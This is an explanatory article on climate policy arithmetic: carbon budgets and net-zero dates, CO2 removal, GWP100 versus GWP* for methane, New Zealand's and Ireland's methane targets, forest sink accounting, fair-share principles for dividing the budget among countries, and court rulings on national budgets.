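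Carbon budgets are most useful for setting a date for net zero. If emissions fell in a straight line from today's level to zero, total emissions would be half of today's annual rate multiplied by the number of years. On that path, the 500 billion tonnes for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.7°C would last 23 years, until about 2049, close to the 2050 date in UNEP's benchmark scenario. If methane cuts went badly and the budget shrank to 300 billion tonnes, the date would be about 2040. With 700 billion, it would be about 2058. All three of these dates fall within the working life of power stations now under construction. For a 67% chance of 2°C, the date would be around 2065. For an even chance of 1.5°C, it would be the start of 2032, far earlier than UNEP's modellers consider feasible.

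The 1.5°C budget is also useful after it runs out. 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Overshooting fast becoming inevitable* explains that the size of the overshoot depends on how far total emissions exceed the budget. In 2023, that assessment estimated that the budget would run out in six to seven years at current emissions, which is close to the 2029 date in the latest estimates. The forecast has therefore been fairly stable, even though the yearly figures fluctuate. Once the budget is exhausted, the same arithmetic gives the amount of CO2 that people would have to remove to get back to 1.5°C.

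### Removing CO2 to bring temperatures down

If removing a tonne cools the planet as much as emitting one warms it, the roughly 320 billion tonnes of removals in UNEP's benchmark scenario would lower the temperature by about 0.14°C, at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. Yet UNEP's figures seem to imply a fall of 0.2–0.3°C, from a peak of 1.7–1.8°C to 1.5°C.

Some of that difference arises only because UNEP's figure for the peak has a higher chance of not being exceeded than its figure for the return, which makes the peak look higher. Using JPI Climate's peak of around 1.7°C, which has an even chance of being exceeded, the fall is about 0.2°C.

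That leaves about 0.06°C that removals can't explain, and the most plausible source is methane. Because methane breaks down within decades, continued emission cuts let its past warming fade without removing anything from the air. The budgets from Forster and colleagues fit this explanation. Their budgets for a 50% chance of holding warming to 1.5°C and 1.7°C differ by 370 billion tonnes of CO2, which accounts for 0.17°C of the 0.2°C difference. The other 0.03°C comes from different assumptions about pollutants other than CO2.

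Methane's share may be even larger, because some of the 320 billion tonnes could go toward offsetting emissions that continue after 2050, such as those from aircraft. Those removals would only prevent further warming. Across the likely range of TCRE, 320 billion tonnes of net removals would cool the planet by 0.09°C to 0.20°C.

Relying on removals alone would take much more. According to *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, from the Austria-based research institute IIASA, reversing each 0.1°C of overshoot would mean permanently storing about five years of current CO2 emissions. This is the rule of thumb for emissions applied in reverse, and the formula gives a similar figure of about 220 billion tonnes. Lowering the temperature by 0.2°C would require removing about 440 billion tonnes.

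The assumption that removals exactly undo the warming from emissions also gets weaker the further the world goes over budget. Forster and colleagues consider it likely to hold for small excesses, but some model studies have found that it holds less well for large ones. UNEP's September 2026 report on overshoot concluded that even optimistic growth in removals is unlikely to reverse more than a few tenths of a degree of warming this century, as Argus Media reported. The same report found that removals could credibly help only if warming peaks well below 2°C and remaining emissions also fall, according to IIASA's *UN report urges immediate action on overshoot*.

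Removing 320 billion tonnes evenly over the rest of the century would mean removing more than 4 billion tonnes a year, far more than current capacity. Global Carbon Project estimates that newer removal methods, which don't include planting trees, now remove about 2 million tonnes a year, equal to less than 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions. New and regrowing forests take up nearly 2 billion tonnes a year, but permanent deforestation releases about twice that amount.

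## Counting different gases and land sinks on one scale

The carbon budget covers only CO2, but most national pledges cover several greenhouse gases. To add methane from cattle to CO2 from power stations, governments need a common unit, and they must all convert to it the same way before anyone can total their pledges. They also need a rule for how much of the CO2 absorbed by their forests they may subtract. The conversion method and the forest rule can each make a country's progress look larger or smaller than its effect on the temperature.

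### How GWP100 works

The common unit is the tonne of CO2-equivalent, the amount of CO2 judged to have the same effect as a given amount of another gas. The conversion factor is the global warming potential over 100 years (GWP100), which Florida State University's *Improved Methane Global Warming Potential (GWP)* compares to an exchange rate. Scientists imagine releasing one tonne of a gas in a single pulse, add up its warming influence over the next 100 years, and divide the total by the same sum for one tonne of CO2:

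GWP100 = ∫₀¹⁰⁰ F_gas(t) dt ÷ ∫₀¹⁰⁰ F_CO2(t) dt

Here F(t) is the radiative forcing t years after the release, meaning the extra energy the gas traps, in watts per square metre. For methane, F(t) usually includes the effect of the ozone and water vapour that form as the gas breaks down.

In its Fifth Assessment Report of 2013, the IPCC gave methane a global warming potential of 28 over 100 years and 84 over 20 years (GWP20). Methane lasts about 12 years in the air, so a pulse does about 80% of its heating in the first 20 years. A pulse of CO2 does only about 27% of its first century's heating in that time. Extending the period from 20 to 100 years therefore increases CO2's total heating proportionally much more than methane's, which lowers the ratio of methane's heating to CO2's.

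UNFCCC's *Common metrics* explains that the 100-year period is a convention that governments first put into practice under the Kyoto Protocol. At Katowice in 2018, the parties to the Paris Agreement adopted decision 18/CMA.1, which requires them to report total emissions using the Fifth Assessment Report's 100-year values. *Net-zero emission targets for major emitting countries consistent with the Paris Agreement* notes that they may add figures in another metric but not replace the standard ones. A draft decision on reporting under the 1992 Convention, UNFCCC (2022), uses the same values but leaves out the separate one for fossil methane. A tonne of methane from a leaking gas well therefore counts the same as a tonne from a cow, although the gas well's methane turns into CO2 that is new to the atmosphere.

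The choice of period matters most for countries with a lot of livestock. Under GWP100, methane made up 36% of Ireland's emissions in 2024 and 12% of the rest of the EU's, according to *Reply to Comment on ‘National temperature neutrality, agricultural methane and climate policy’* (Duffy, Doedens and colleagues, 2026). Under GWP20, those shares would be about 62% and 30%, because methane's value rises while the value for nitrous oxide, the other main farm gas, hardly changes. If Ireland cut its methane by 30% and did nothing else, it could report an 11% fall in total emissions under GWP100 or 19% under GWP20.

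### Equal totals, unequal warming

Suppose two countries each report 28 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2-equivalent every year, calculated with GWP100. One emits 28 Mt of CO2 and the other 1 Mt of methane. The first country adds about the same amount of warming every decade. The second country's warming nearly levels off after a few decades, because its old methane breaks down almost as fast as it emits more.

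A metric called GWP* (pronounced "GWP star") was designed to reflect this difference. It treats a change in the rate of methane emissions as equivalent to a one-off release of CO2. Smith, Cain and Allen (2021), in *Further improvement of warming-equivalent emissions calculation*, give this formula for methane:

CO2-warming-equivalent emissions = 128 × methane emitted this year − 120 × methane emitted 20 years ago

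This equals 8 times this year's emissions plus 120 times the change in emissions over the past 20 years. The 120 reflects how quickly temperature responds to a change in emissions, and the 8 reflects how slowly the climate adjusts to steady methane emissions. The table applies both metrics to one source of methane.

| Methane, 20 years ago and now (Mt a year) | GWP100 (Mt CO2-equivalent a year) | GWP* (Mt CO2-equivalent a year) |
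|---|---|---|
| Steady: 1.0 and 1.0 | 28 | 8 |
| Down 10%: 1.0 and 0.9 | 25.2 | −4.8 |
| Down 30%: 1.0 and 0.7 | 19.6 | −30.4 |
| Up 10%: 1.0 and 1.1 | 30.8 | 20.8 |
| New source: 0 and 1.0 | 28 | 128 |

A negative figure means that the warming from the source is shrinking, as if someone were removing CO2 from the air, but the source still keeps the planet warmer than it would otherwise be. Under GWP*, cutting emissions by about 6% over 20 years, or 0.3% a year, is enough to bring the figure to zero.

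The new source counts for 128 Mt a year for its first 20 years and 8 Mt a year after that. Over a century that totals 3,200 Mt, not far from the 2,800 Mt under GWP100. For a new source, the two metrics differ mainly in timing, because GWP100 spreads the effect evenly over the century, although most of it arrives in the first two decades.

### The argument over using GWP* for national targets

Supporters of GWP* say that targets should reflect how emissions affect temperature. _Demonstrating GWP*_, a 2020 paper by Lynch and colleagues, warns that using GWP100 to direct climate strategy could be "unfair, inefficient, and dangerous". They consider it unfair because a country that reaches net zero CO2 emissions stops adding to warming but leaves its past warming in place. A country with steady methane emissions has also nearly stopped adding to warming, yet a GWP100 target could require it to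 undo some of the warming it has already caused.

Critics object that GWP* measures each country against its own past emissions. *When you wish upon a (GWP) star* calls this "grandfathering", meaning that countries with high past emissions are allowed to keep emitting at that level. Suppose a rich country emits a steady 1 Mt of methane a year, while a poorer country of the same size has risen from 0.1 to 0.2 Mt over 20 years as its farmers bought more cattle. Under GWP*, the rich country's figure is 8 Mt and the poorer country's is 13.6 Mt, although the poorer country emits a fifth as much methane. Under GWP100, the figures are 28 and 5.6 Mt.

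Both sides accept that methane is short-lived, but they disagree about whether a country may treat the warming its livestock already sustain as a given. The comparison with CO2 helps the supporters less than it first appears to, because a country can reduce its methane warming by emitting less, without removing anything from the air. The world also needs that reduction. Cain, Jenkins and colleagues (2021), in *Methane and the Paris Agreement temperature goals*, found that methane cuts lower temperatures by 0.1°C between 2020 and 2050 in the median 1.5°C scenario. GWP* is therefore better suited to projecting temperature from a global emissions path than to deciding what each country owes.

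It would also complicate carbon trading. A permanent cut of 1 tonne a year in methane emissions has about the same effect over 20 years as removing 2,560 tonnes of CO2. If a farmer sells that cut as an offset and the herd later returns to its old size, the benefit disappears while the buyer's CO2 stays in the air. *Ensuring that offsets and other internationally transferred mitigation outcomes contribute effectively* describes such trades as physically sound but identifies the need to maintain the cut indefinitely as a serious obstacle.

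The reporting rule keeps GWP* out of the parties' official totals, but they can still use the same reasoning to set domestic targets. New Zealand has done so, and Ireland's official advisers want Ireland to do the same.

### New Zealand's methane target

New Zealand has five million people, about 10 million cattle and 26 million sheep, and nearly half its emissions come from agriculture, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Methane target lowered, taxes ruled out*. Its climate law takes a "split-gas" approach, setting separate targets for different gases. By 2050, biological methane had to fall 24–47% below its 2017 level and all other greenhouse gases had to reach net zero.

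In November 2024, New Zealand's independent Climate Change Commission advised raising the target for methane cuts to 35–47%. The government had meanwhile asked a separate panel of scientists what cut would cause "no additional warming" compared with 2017. The panel answered 14–24%, and the government adopted that range as its new target in October 2025. Parliament took the bill through all its readings on 9 December, the day after its introduction, and the *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025* came into force on 17 December. The act also removed New Zealand's NDC from the criteria for setting limits in its emissions trading scheme.

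The government defended the decision mainly on economic grounds. The Ministry for the Environment's *Government Response to the Climate Change Commission Report* (2025) reports that farming and other primary industries supply 82.5% of goods exports. Its modelling suggested that the Commission's full advice, which also included a tougher target for the other gases, would make agricultural output 17% lower and GDP 2.2% lower in 2050. The same advice would have reduced the warming caused by New Zealand in 2100 by 20–27% compared with current projections.

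The Commission had already rejected the "no additional warming" principle. It warned that the principle would lead to either more warming overall or steeper, costlier cuts in CO2 and other gases, according to 1News' *Fears weaker methane target signals a wider climate action retreat* (2025). Twenty-six scientists from New Zealand and abroad signed an open letter against the panel's review in June 2025, and one of them, Drew Shindell, said it set a "dangerous precedent", The Spinoff reports.

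According to the ministry's own document, existing policies already put New Zealand on course to cut methane by about 25% by 2050, slightly more than the top of the new target range. This may be the most awkward figure for the government, because meeting the target would require no cuts beyond those officials already expected.

The panel's range is wide because it covers global outcomes from 1.5°C to 2.7°C. A tonne of methane traps more heat when there is less methane in the air, so New Zealand has to cut more to hold its warming steady if other countries cut deeply. Nathan Melia, a researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, identified 24% as the cut consistent with the Paris Agreement. A government that aims for 14% is in effect planning for other countries to miss the temperature goal.

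### Ireland's temperature neutrality debate

Irish law requires a "climate neutral" economy by 2050 but does not clearly define the term. The Climate Change Advisory Council, which proposes the country's carbon budgets, interprets it as "temperature neutrality", meaning that Ireland's total contribution to warming stops growing. In December 2024 it proposed limits on that basis of 160 Mt of CO2-equivalent for 2031–2035 and a provisional 120 Mt for 2036–2040.

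The physicist Joseph Wheatley had argued for this approach earlier. In *Temperature neutrality and Irish methane policy* (2023), he calculated that phasing out fossil CO2 by 2050, along with modest but sustained cuts in farm methane, could stabilise Ireland's contribution to warming early. In a later exchange with Duffy and colleagues, he pointed out that Irish methane would fall by 41% under temperature neutrality, compared with 24% for the EU in a scenario that reaches net zero for all gases.

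That 41% is far above New Zealand's 14–24%, though both are based on a standard of causing no further warming. This is probably because New Zealand applies the standard only to methane and still requires net zero for all other gases. Ireland would apply it to all gases together, so extra methane cuts could offset continued CO2 and nitrous oxide emissions.

Duffy and colleagues reply that Ireland has more to cut, because its farm methane has risen by about 13% since 1990 while the EU's has fallen by over 20%. Even after the 41% cut, Irish methane emissions per person would be more than 5.5 times those in the rest of the EU. When they tested the Council's plan in a climate model, assuming slower global cuts than the Council had, Ireland's contribution to warming stopped being stable as early as 2056.

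Their most important objection is that other countries might copy Ireland. The Council's calculation assumes that the rest of the world will make steep methane cuts. Each country that aims only to stabilise its own warming leaves more of those cuts to the others, which gives them a reason to do the same. If they all did, nobody would make the cuts the calculation depends on. Wheatley's argument therefore works for one small country, but not for a pledge system in which every country uses the same rule.

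Temperature neutrality also poses a legal difficulty for Ireland, because the EU defines climate neutrality as net zero for all greenhouse gases and Ireland has a binding EU target to cut emissions by 42% between 2005 and 2030. Moriarty and Daly (2025), in *Basing Ireland’s carbon budgets on temperature neutrality would undermine obligations*, expect other member states to refuse to make up any shortfall. Ireland's government may try to change the rules, since its programme commits it to seeking a "reclassification" of farm methane in EU and international accounting, according to Greenpeace (2025).

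An Irish parliamentary committee recommended against temperature neutrality, and in March 2026 a coalition including Friends of the Earth Europe (2026) was still urging the government to follow that advice. In November, the government again postponed its 2026 climate plan, The Irish Times reported in *Delay of 2026 Climate Action Plan branded ‘absolute joke’* (2026).

Split-gas targets would avoid much of this dispute. If a country sets one target for methane in tonnes and another for long-lived gases, anyone can calculate the warming without choosing a rate for converting one into the other. New Zealand's experience shows that governments can still weaken such a target, but they have to do it openly, by changing a number in a law.

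### Who gets credit for forest growth

Most governments count the CO2 absorbed by land differently from the global models behind carbon budgets. Forests take up CO2 when people plant trees or let cleared land regrow, but they also grow faster because the air contains more CO2. The models treat this extra growth as natural. Most governments count all the CO2 absorbed on "managed" land, whatever the cause, because forest surveys measure how much the trees have grown and cannot easily separate the reasons. Governments also classify much more forest as managed than the models do.

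Giacomo Grassi, a scientist at the European Commission's research centre, and colleagues measured the effect in *Harmonising the land-use flux estimates of global models and national inventories* (2023). For 2000–2020, the models showed land use releasing an average of 4.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, while national inventories showed it absorbing 1.9 billion. The gap of 6.7 billion tonnes equals about 15% of current global CO2 emissions. Most of it closed when the researchers added the extra growth in managed forests to the models' figures, so the gap comes mainly from a difference in definitions.

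Either definition works if people use it consistently. But comparing emissions from national inventories with a budget from the models counts some natural uptake twice, because the inventories subtract it from emissions and the models already include it when estimating how much warming each tonne causes. Taking 6.7 billion tonnes off the world's yearly emissions would make the budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.7°C appear to last almost 14 years instead of 11.5, with no change in the atmosphere.

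Individual countries can look better in the same way. Suppose a country emits 100 Mt of CO2 from fossil fuels and its forests absorb 40 Mt, so it reports 60 Mt. If rising CO2 levels then increase the forests' uptake to 50 Mt, the country can report a 17% cut in net emissions without taking any action.

The error also affects net zero. If governments declared global net zero from their inventories while the gap was still 6.7 billion tonnes, emissions as the models define them would continue at that rate, adding about 0.03°C per decade. The gap should narrow as CO2 levels stop rising and the extra growth slows. *Aligning climate scenarios to emissions inventories shifts global benchmarks* (Matthew Gidden, Grassi and colleagues, 2023) converts the IPCC's pathways to the definition governments use, and shows that on that basis the world has to reach net zero CO2 up to five years earlier and emit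 less in total before then. It also shows that weakening natural uptake could later hide real progress, because a country might plant new forests and still report a shrinking sink.

Converting the pathways is easier than persuading nearly 200 governments to rewrite their inventories. But anyone adding up the pledges has to make this correction before comparing the total with a 1.5°C or 2°C benchmark.

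## Dividing the carbon budget among countries

With a carbon budget and a common unit, governments could divide the budget among themselves and base their pledges on the result, but they have never agreed on how to divide it. Researchers have proposed many formulas, and a country with decades of emissions left under one can have already emitted far more than its share under another. *Implications of various effort-sharing approaches for national carbon budgets and emission pathways* (van den Berg, 2019) reports shares for the United States ranging from 160 billion tonnes of CO2 to less than minus 300 billion, out of a global budget of about 1,000 billion tonnes for 2011–2100. A country with a negative share would have to take CO2 out of the air or pay for cuts elsewhere.

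### Six formulas

The table gives simplified versions of the main formulas.

| Principle | Country's budget | What the letters mean |
|---|---|---|
| Current emissions (grandfathering) | B × s | B: the global budget; s: the country's share of current emissions |
| Equal shares per person | B × p | p: the country's share of world population |
| Convergence | B × [(1 − w) × s + w × p] | w: a weight between 0 and 1, often 0.5 |
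| Historical responsibility | (B + H) × p − h | H and h: emissions since a chosen start date, by the world and by the country |
| Capability | n × [1 − r × (g ÷ G)^(1/3)] | n: the country's future emissions without climate policy; g and G: income per person in the country and the world; r: a rate that makes all the budgets add up to B |
| Greenhouse Development Rights | n − k × (N − B) | N: the world's future emissions without climate policy; k: the country's share of global responsibility and capacity |

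Grandfathering lets every country keep its present share of emissions, so all countries cut at the same rate. The argument for it is that long-established use creates a right. *Warming assessment of the bottom-up Paris Agreement emissions pledges* (Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen, 2018) reports that no government openly supports grandfathering, but that many developed countries' targets implicitly match it. The main objection is that it gives the largest shares to the countries that pollute most.

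Giving each person an equal share of the budget treats the atmosphere as common property. This suits populous countries with low emissions per person, above all India. But it ignores past emissions, so a person in Britain gets as much as a person in Kenya, despite Britain's two centuries of burning coal. The shares also depend on which population is counted. Using today's population fixes them now, but including future generations gives more to countries whose populations are still growing.

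Convergence is a compromise between grandfathering and equal shares. In its yearly form, each country's emissions per person move in a straight line from today's level to a common level by a set date, such as 2050. The Global Commons Institute, a British campaign group, promoted the idea in the 1990s as "contraction and convergence". High emitters avoid a sudden drop but keep a larger share throughout the transition. fair-shares' *Allocation Approaches*, the guide to a software tool for calculating national shares, warns that averaging grandfathering with equal shares gives an incoherent result rather than a neutral one.

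Historical responsibility divides past and future emissions combined among countries by population, then subtracts what each has already emitted. Brazil proposed a scheme based on responsibility in 1997, and the idea appeals to countries that industrialised late. It rests on the principle that polluters should pay. Critics reply that nobody in 1880 knew that burning coal would warm the planet, so it is unfair to hold today's citizens responsible for it. Ignorance is a reasonable defence against blame, but it doesn't justify keeping the benefits. *A principle-based framework to determine countries' fair warming contributions* (Li, Pelz et al., 2025) therefore also tests a "beneficiary pays" rule, using each country's fossil fuel sales since 1900 as a rough measure of its gains.

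Under the capability principle, richer countries make deeper cuts because they can better afford them. In van den Berg's version, a country with twice the world's average income per person cuts its emissions by 12.6% when the average cut is 10%. The difference is this small because the formula uses the cube root of relative income, to allow for each further cut costing more than the last. Low-income countries gain most from the principle. Its weakness is that it ignores how much a country has polluted in the past. The results also depend on how analysts compare incomes. Using market exchange rates instead of purchasing power would raise India's budget by 40 billion tonnes and lower the EU's by 48 billion.

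Greenhouse Development Rights, which Paul Baer and colleagues proposed in 2008, combines responsibility for emissions with capacity to pay, and protects a right to development. Like a tax-free allowance, income below a threshold doesn't count towards a country's capacity. The fair-shares tool sets the threshold at $7,500 per person a year. Because the threshold applies to each person's income, a poor country with a wealthy minority still has some capacity to pay.

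This formula divides up the cuts instead of the budget, which is why it produces such large negative numbers. Suppose the world would emit 4,000 billion tonnes without climate policy and has a budget of 1,000 billion, so it has to avoid 3,000 billion. A country with a quarter of global responsibility and capacity has to avoid 750 billion. If it would have emitted only 450 billion, its budget is minus 300 billion. The formula favours poor countries, but it depends on forecasts of emissions without climate policy, and governments don't accept one another's forecasts. A country gets a larger budget if it can persuade others that its emissions would have risen sharply.

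### A division among four emitters

The effect of each way of dividing the budget can be shown using CSIRO's figures for the remaining budget for 1.7°C, 510 billion tonnes, and for each country's share of fossil CO2 emissions. The population figures are from JIRCAS, a Japanese research centre, for the three countries, from Trading Economics for the EU, and from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) for the world.

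| | Share of population | Share of fossil CO2 | Grandfathering (billion tonnes) | Convergence, w = 0.5 | Equal shares | Years the equal share would last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 13% | 66 | 44 | 22 | 4 |
| EU | 5.4% | 6% | 31 | 29 | 28 | 12 |
| China | 17.0% | 32% | 163 | 125 | 87 | 7 |
| India | 17.8% | 8% | 41 | 66 | 91 | 30 |
| Rest of the world | 55.5% | 41% | 209 | 246 | 283 | 18 |

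The last column assumes that fossil emissions stay at their 2026 level. The division is approximate because the budget also has to cover emissions from deforestation. Including them would change the figures for countries such as Brazil.

Moving from grandfathering to equal shares cuts the American budget by two thirds, nearly halves China's, and more than doubles India's. China's share of emissions is almost twice its share of population, so on this choice its interests are close to those of the United States and opposed to India's. The choice makes little difference to the EU, whose share of emissions is now close to its share of population.

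The EU could lose much more under historical responsibility. Under the formula, an earlier start date increases the budget of any country that emitted less than its population share during the added years and shrinks the budget of any country that emitted more. In van den Berg's calculations, starting in 1850 instead of 1990 gives China and India about 60 billion tonnes more each. For China, that is about two thirds of its equal share in the table.

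Under Greenhouse Development Rights, counting emissions from 1990 instead of 1850 adds 90–100 billion tonnes to the budgets of the United States and the EU, and cuts China's by 95 billion and India's by 35 billion. Giving more weight to responsibility and less to capability helps the EU and Japan, which have fairly low emissions for their income, and hurts Russia, which has high emissions for its income.

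Analysts can also reduce historical responsibility without changing the start date, by giving older emissions less weight. The physical argument for doing this is that land and oceans have already absorbed some of that CO2, while the moral argument against it is that responsibility for harm doesn't fade with time. At a discount rate of 2% a year, van den Berg's default, a tonne emitted in 1850 counts for only a few per cent of a tonne emitted today, so nineteenth-century emissions have little effect on the result even when the start date is 1850.

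### How wide the range is

Van den Berg's division of a 1,000-billion-tonne budget shows the disagreement most fully. Under Greenhouse Development Rights, China and India together receive more than 80% of the budget, and India's share exceeds the American one by 820 billion tonnes. Some of this imbalance comes from the method, which held each country's responsibility and capacity constant after 2030, although poorer countries are likely to catch up. Using the same principle to set yearly emissions, and allowing for some catching up, raised the American budget from about minus 300 billion to minus 150 billion tonnes.

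The paper's co-authors, who came from many countries, answered a questionnaire on details such as the start date and the discount rate, and they rarely agreed. The paper used the most common answers as its defaults, which is sensible for a calculation but doesn't make those answers fair.

*Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* (Dekker, Hof and colleagues, 2025) separated these moral choices from scientific uncertainty and from global decisions. The moral choices substantially affect countries' fair shares in the short run. Global decisions on the temperature target and on gases other than CO2 become more important in the long run. Better science is therefore unlikely to settle what countries should pledge for 2035.

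For the United States, the EU and Japan, every principle except grandfathering gives a smaller budget than they would get under the cheapest global plan, which cuts emissions wherever that costs least. The cheapest plan can still be fair if rich countries pay for cuts in poorer ones. Dekker and colleagues put the total international finance needed at between $0.5 trillion and $7.4 trillion in 2030. The top of that range is almost 15 times the bottom, so agreeing to pay without agreeing on an amount would leave most of the argument unresolved.

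### Whether grandfathering belongs on the list

Van den Berg includes grandfathering as an expression of national sovereignty, while Li and colleagues leave it out because they don't consider it a basis for fair distribution. Li and colleagues have the better case. An equity principle should give people with small shares some reason to accept them, and a farmer in Malawi has no reason to accept a small share just because other countries already emit more. Grandfathering does have a sound practical point behind it, since a country can't replace all its power stations in a year. That justifies giving the country time to change, along with a duty to pay for the delay, but not a permanent claim to more of the budget.

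Grandfathering is off the list, but most studies of fair shares still include it in effect, because they start each country's path at its present emissions and bend it towards a fairer level. Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues (2025) show in *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* that such paths reward past inaction, and reward it more each time researchers update them.

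Suppose two countries of the same size each emitted 100 million tonnes in 2016. By 2026 one has cut its emissions to 70 million and the other has done nothing. If analysts now draw a straight line from each country's current level to zero in 2050, the first gets a total of 840 million tonnes and the second 1,200 million. The second country gets 360 million tonnes more because it did not cut its emissions. Robiou du Pont and colleagues instead apply the equity principle immediately, which makes a country's fair path drop abruptly from its actual emissions. Nobody expects a country to follow such a path at home. The size of the drop indicates how much it would have to cut emissions abroad by financing reductions there.

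### When a fair share is already used up

Li and colleagues divided the warming allowed between 1850 and 2050, including warming from methane and other gases, among 195 countries. By 2021, between 84 and 90 of them, depending on the principle used to divide it, had used up their shares for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. In the central case, which combines equal shares with responsibility since 1850, these included 59 of the 68 countries that the UN ranks as having very high human development.

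Britain, France, Germany, Australia and the United States were among the first to use up their shares of the carbon budget, and many very highly developed countries had done so before 1990. South Korea had 52% of its share left in 1990 but used it up by 2006. China's ran out in 2021, while India still had 77% left. The choice of start date affected the results more than any other factor Li and colleagues examined. A 1990 start makes the debts smaller, but most of the countries in debt stay in debt.

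Even the deepest domestic emissions cuts in the models would leave the United States, Canada, Russia and the EU over their shares of the carbon budget. India's remaining share, by contrast, is about ten times what it would emit under its deepest cuts. Li and colleagues conclude that countries over their shares should cut emissions as deeply as they can, remove CO2 and support cuts in other countries.

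*Using net-zero carbon debt to track climate overshoot responsibility* (Pelz, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating a region's carbon debt by adding its past emissions to those expected before it reaches net zero, then subtracting its fair share. In the main example, which uses equal shares of the 1.5°C budget counted from 1990, North America would owe about 201 billion tonnes and eastern Asia 101 billion, even if both reached net zero by 2050. Sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia would owe nothing this century.

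The debt measure also takes account of future behaviour. Pelz and colleagues separate the regions that will use up their shares before 2030 from those that will do so later. The later group has 58% of the world's people. It accounts for only 3% of the overshoot in 2050 if every country keeps its pledges, but 40% by 2100 if countries merely continue their current policies. Rich countries are responsible for most of the debt so far, but developing countries still need to act.

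Another estimate, republished by Changemakr Asia, adds countries' carbon debts since 1990 to their excessive claims on the future budget. By this estimate, on top of meeting their existing targets, the United States would have to cut, remove or finance another 167 billion tonnes, China 150 billion and the EU 48 billion. The total, 365 billion tonnes, is more than all the removals in UNEP's benchmark scenario for this century. Removal alone is therefore very unlikely to repay the debt, and the three would have to repay most of it by cutting emissions faster, at home or abroad.

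The debt could also be monetary. *Compensation for atmospheric appropriation* (Fanning and Hickel, 2023) prices the excess using the carbon prices in IPCC scenarios and treats the total as compensation owed to countries that stay within their shares. Converting tonnes into dollars makes the obligation easier to pay but adds another disputed number, since no market sets a price for carbon over a century. Li (2025) instead proposes a framework for sharing out both the work of removing CO2 and the emissions that countries may still produce after net zero.

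### What happens when each country picks its own principle

Since each party judges whether its own contribution is fair, a government can choose the formula that demands least of it. In the table of four emitters, if the United States, the EU and China take their grandfathered shares while India and the rest of the world take equal shares, the claims add up to 634 billion tonnes, 24% more than the budget. The claims exceed the budget even though they rely on only two principles and each party could defend its own.

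Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen ran this test for the whole world in 2018. They started with a global emissions path that had a better than 66% chance of keeping warming below 2°C, with a central estimate of 1.7°C in 2100. They divided those emissions among countries under each of five principles, which were grandfathering, equal shares, historical responsibility, capability and Greenhouse Development Rights. They then assigned each country whichever of the five allocations gave it the most emissions between 2010 and 2100.

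Grandfathering was the easiest option for 47 countries, historical responsibility for 44, Greenhouse Development Rights for 41, capability for 35 and equal shares for only five. When every country's easiest option was added up, the central estimate of warming in 2100 rose from 1.7°C to 2.3°C. The estimate was 2.0°C when the calculation started from a path that met the 1.5°C limit.

The emissions in the 2.3°C case also matched an average reading of countries' pledges for 2030. Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen call the match a coincidence. It does not show that governments chose their targets this way, since they could have reached the same total while ignoring fairness altogether. The test shows only that every country could follow a recognised principle in good faith and the world would still miss the goal by a wide margin.

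When a treaty has no agreed division of the carbon budget, checking whether each pledge is fair can't show whether the pledges are sufficient together. A government may argue sincerely and well that its pledge is fair, but this may not help close the gap between the pledges and the temperature goal. Either somebody has to compare the governments' claims with one another, or the goal has to be strict enough to allow for their disagreement.

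Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen lowered the global emissions path, let every country choose again, and repeated this until the total fitted the original limit. To keep warming well below 2°C, each country had to calculate its easiest share as if the goal were 1.3°C. To return to 1.5°C, the figure was 1.1°C. Under this approach, governments wouldn't have to agree on a principle, but they would have to agree on a much lower temperature, which is hardly easier. The approach has also become less realistic since 2018, because human-caused warming has passed 1.3°C and countries would now have to plan for a temperature below the current one.

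Another weakness of the method is that it works only with a closed list of principles, because otherwise a government that doesn't like its share could always invent a new principle. Governments would fight over the list much as they have fought over the shares, because the list affects each country's share. Dropping grandfathering, for example, would make the countries that prefer it cut emissions more and leave more of the budget for everyone else.

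### National budgets in court

Courts have begun to rule on how much individual countries must cut their emissions, though they have mostly avoided choosing a principle for dividing the carbon budget. Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, brought the first major case. In 2015, the Hague District Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019.

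The court in The Hague used the IPCC's 2007 range of 25–40% emission cuts for developed countries instead of calculating a national carbon budget. The range came from 16 studies that used different ideas of fairness, and the judges took the bottom of it as the least the state could do. This was a cautious way to overrule a government, since nobody could accuse the court of inventing its own theory of justice. But Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen point out that if courts everywhere held governments only to the bottom of the range, the result would fall short of the Paris goals and be close to the scenario they tested.

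Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used a national carbon budget in its order of March 2021. The government's environmental advisory council had estimated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020 onwards, based on its share of world population and a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.75°C. Germany's climate law allowed enough emissions by 2030 to leave less than 1 billion tonnes of that budget. The court thought the estimate too uncertain to justify striking down the 2030 target, but it still held the law partly unconstitutional, because using up most of the budget by 2030 would force drastic restrictions on people's freedom afterwards. It ordered parliament to set out the cuts after 2030. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target from 55% to 65% below 1990 levels and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

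The advisory council's budget was generous to Germany because it counted emissions only from 2016, just after governments adopted the Paris Agreement. By Li and colleagues' calculations, which start in 1850, Germany had already emitted more than its share. The court's reasoning worked because even the generous budget was nearly used up, so the judges didn't need to decide how much responsibility Germany bears for its past industrial emissions.

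In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state's duty includes quantifying its limits on emissions, through a carbon budget or in some other way. KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women, had argued that weak climate policy exposed its members to dangerous heatwaves. The court found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, partly because it had not quantified its limits. Switzerland said there was no established method for calculating a national budget. The judges did not accept this as an excuse, and cited an estimate based on equal shares from 2020 that gave Switzerland 0.44 billion tonnes for a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. With the cuts then under consideration, Switzerland would use up that budget around 2034.

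Robiou du Pont sees a growing role for courts, according to Utrecht University's *Countries' carbon budget math is broken*. So far, however, the Strasbourg ruling requires a figure for a national carbon budget but sets no method for deriving it from the world's budget. A European government could comply by publishing a budget based on equal shares from the present day, which would leave out its earlier emissions.

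## Writing a national pledge and the limits on a country's discretion

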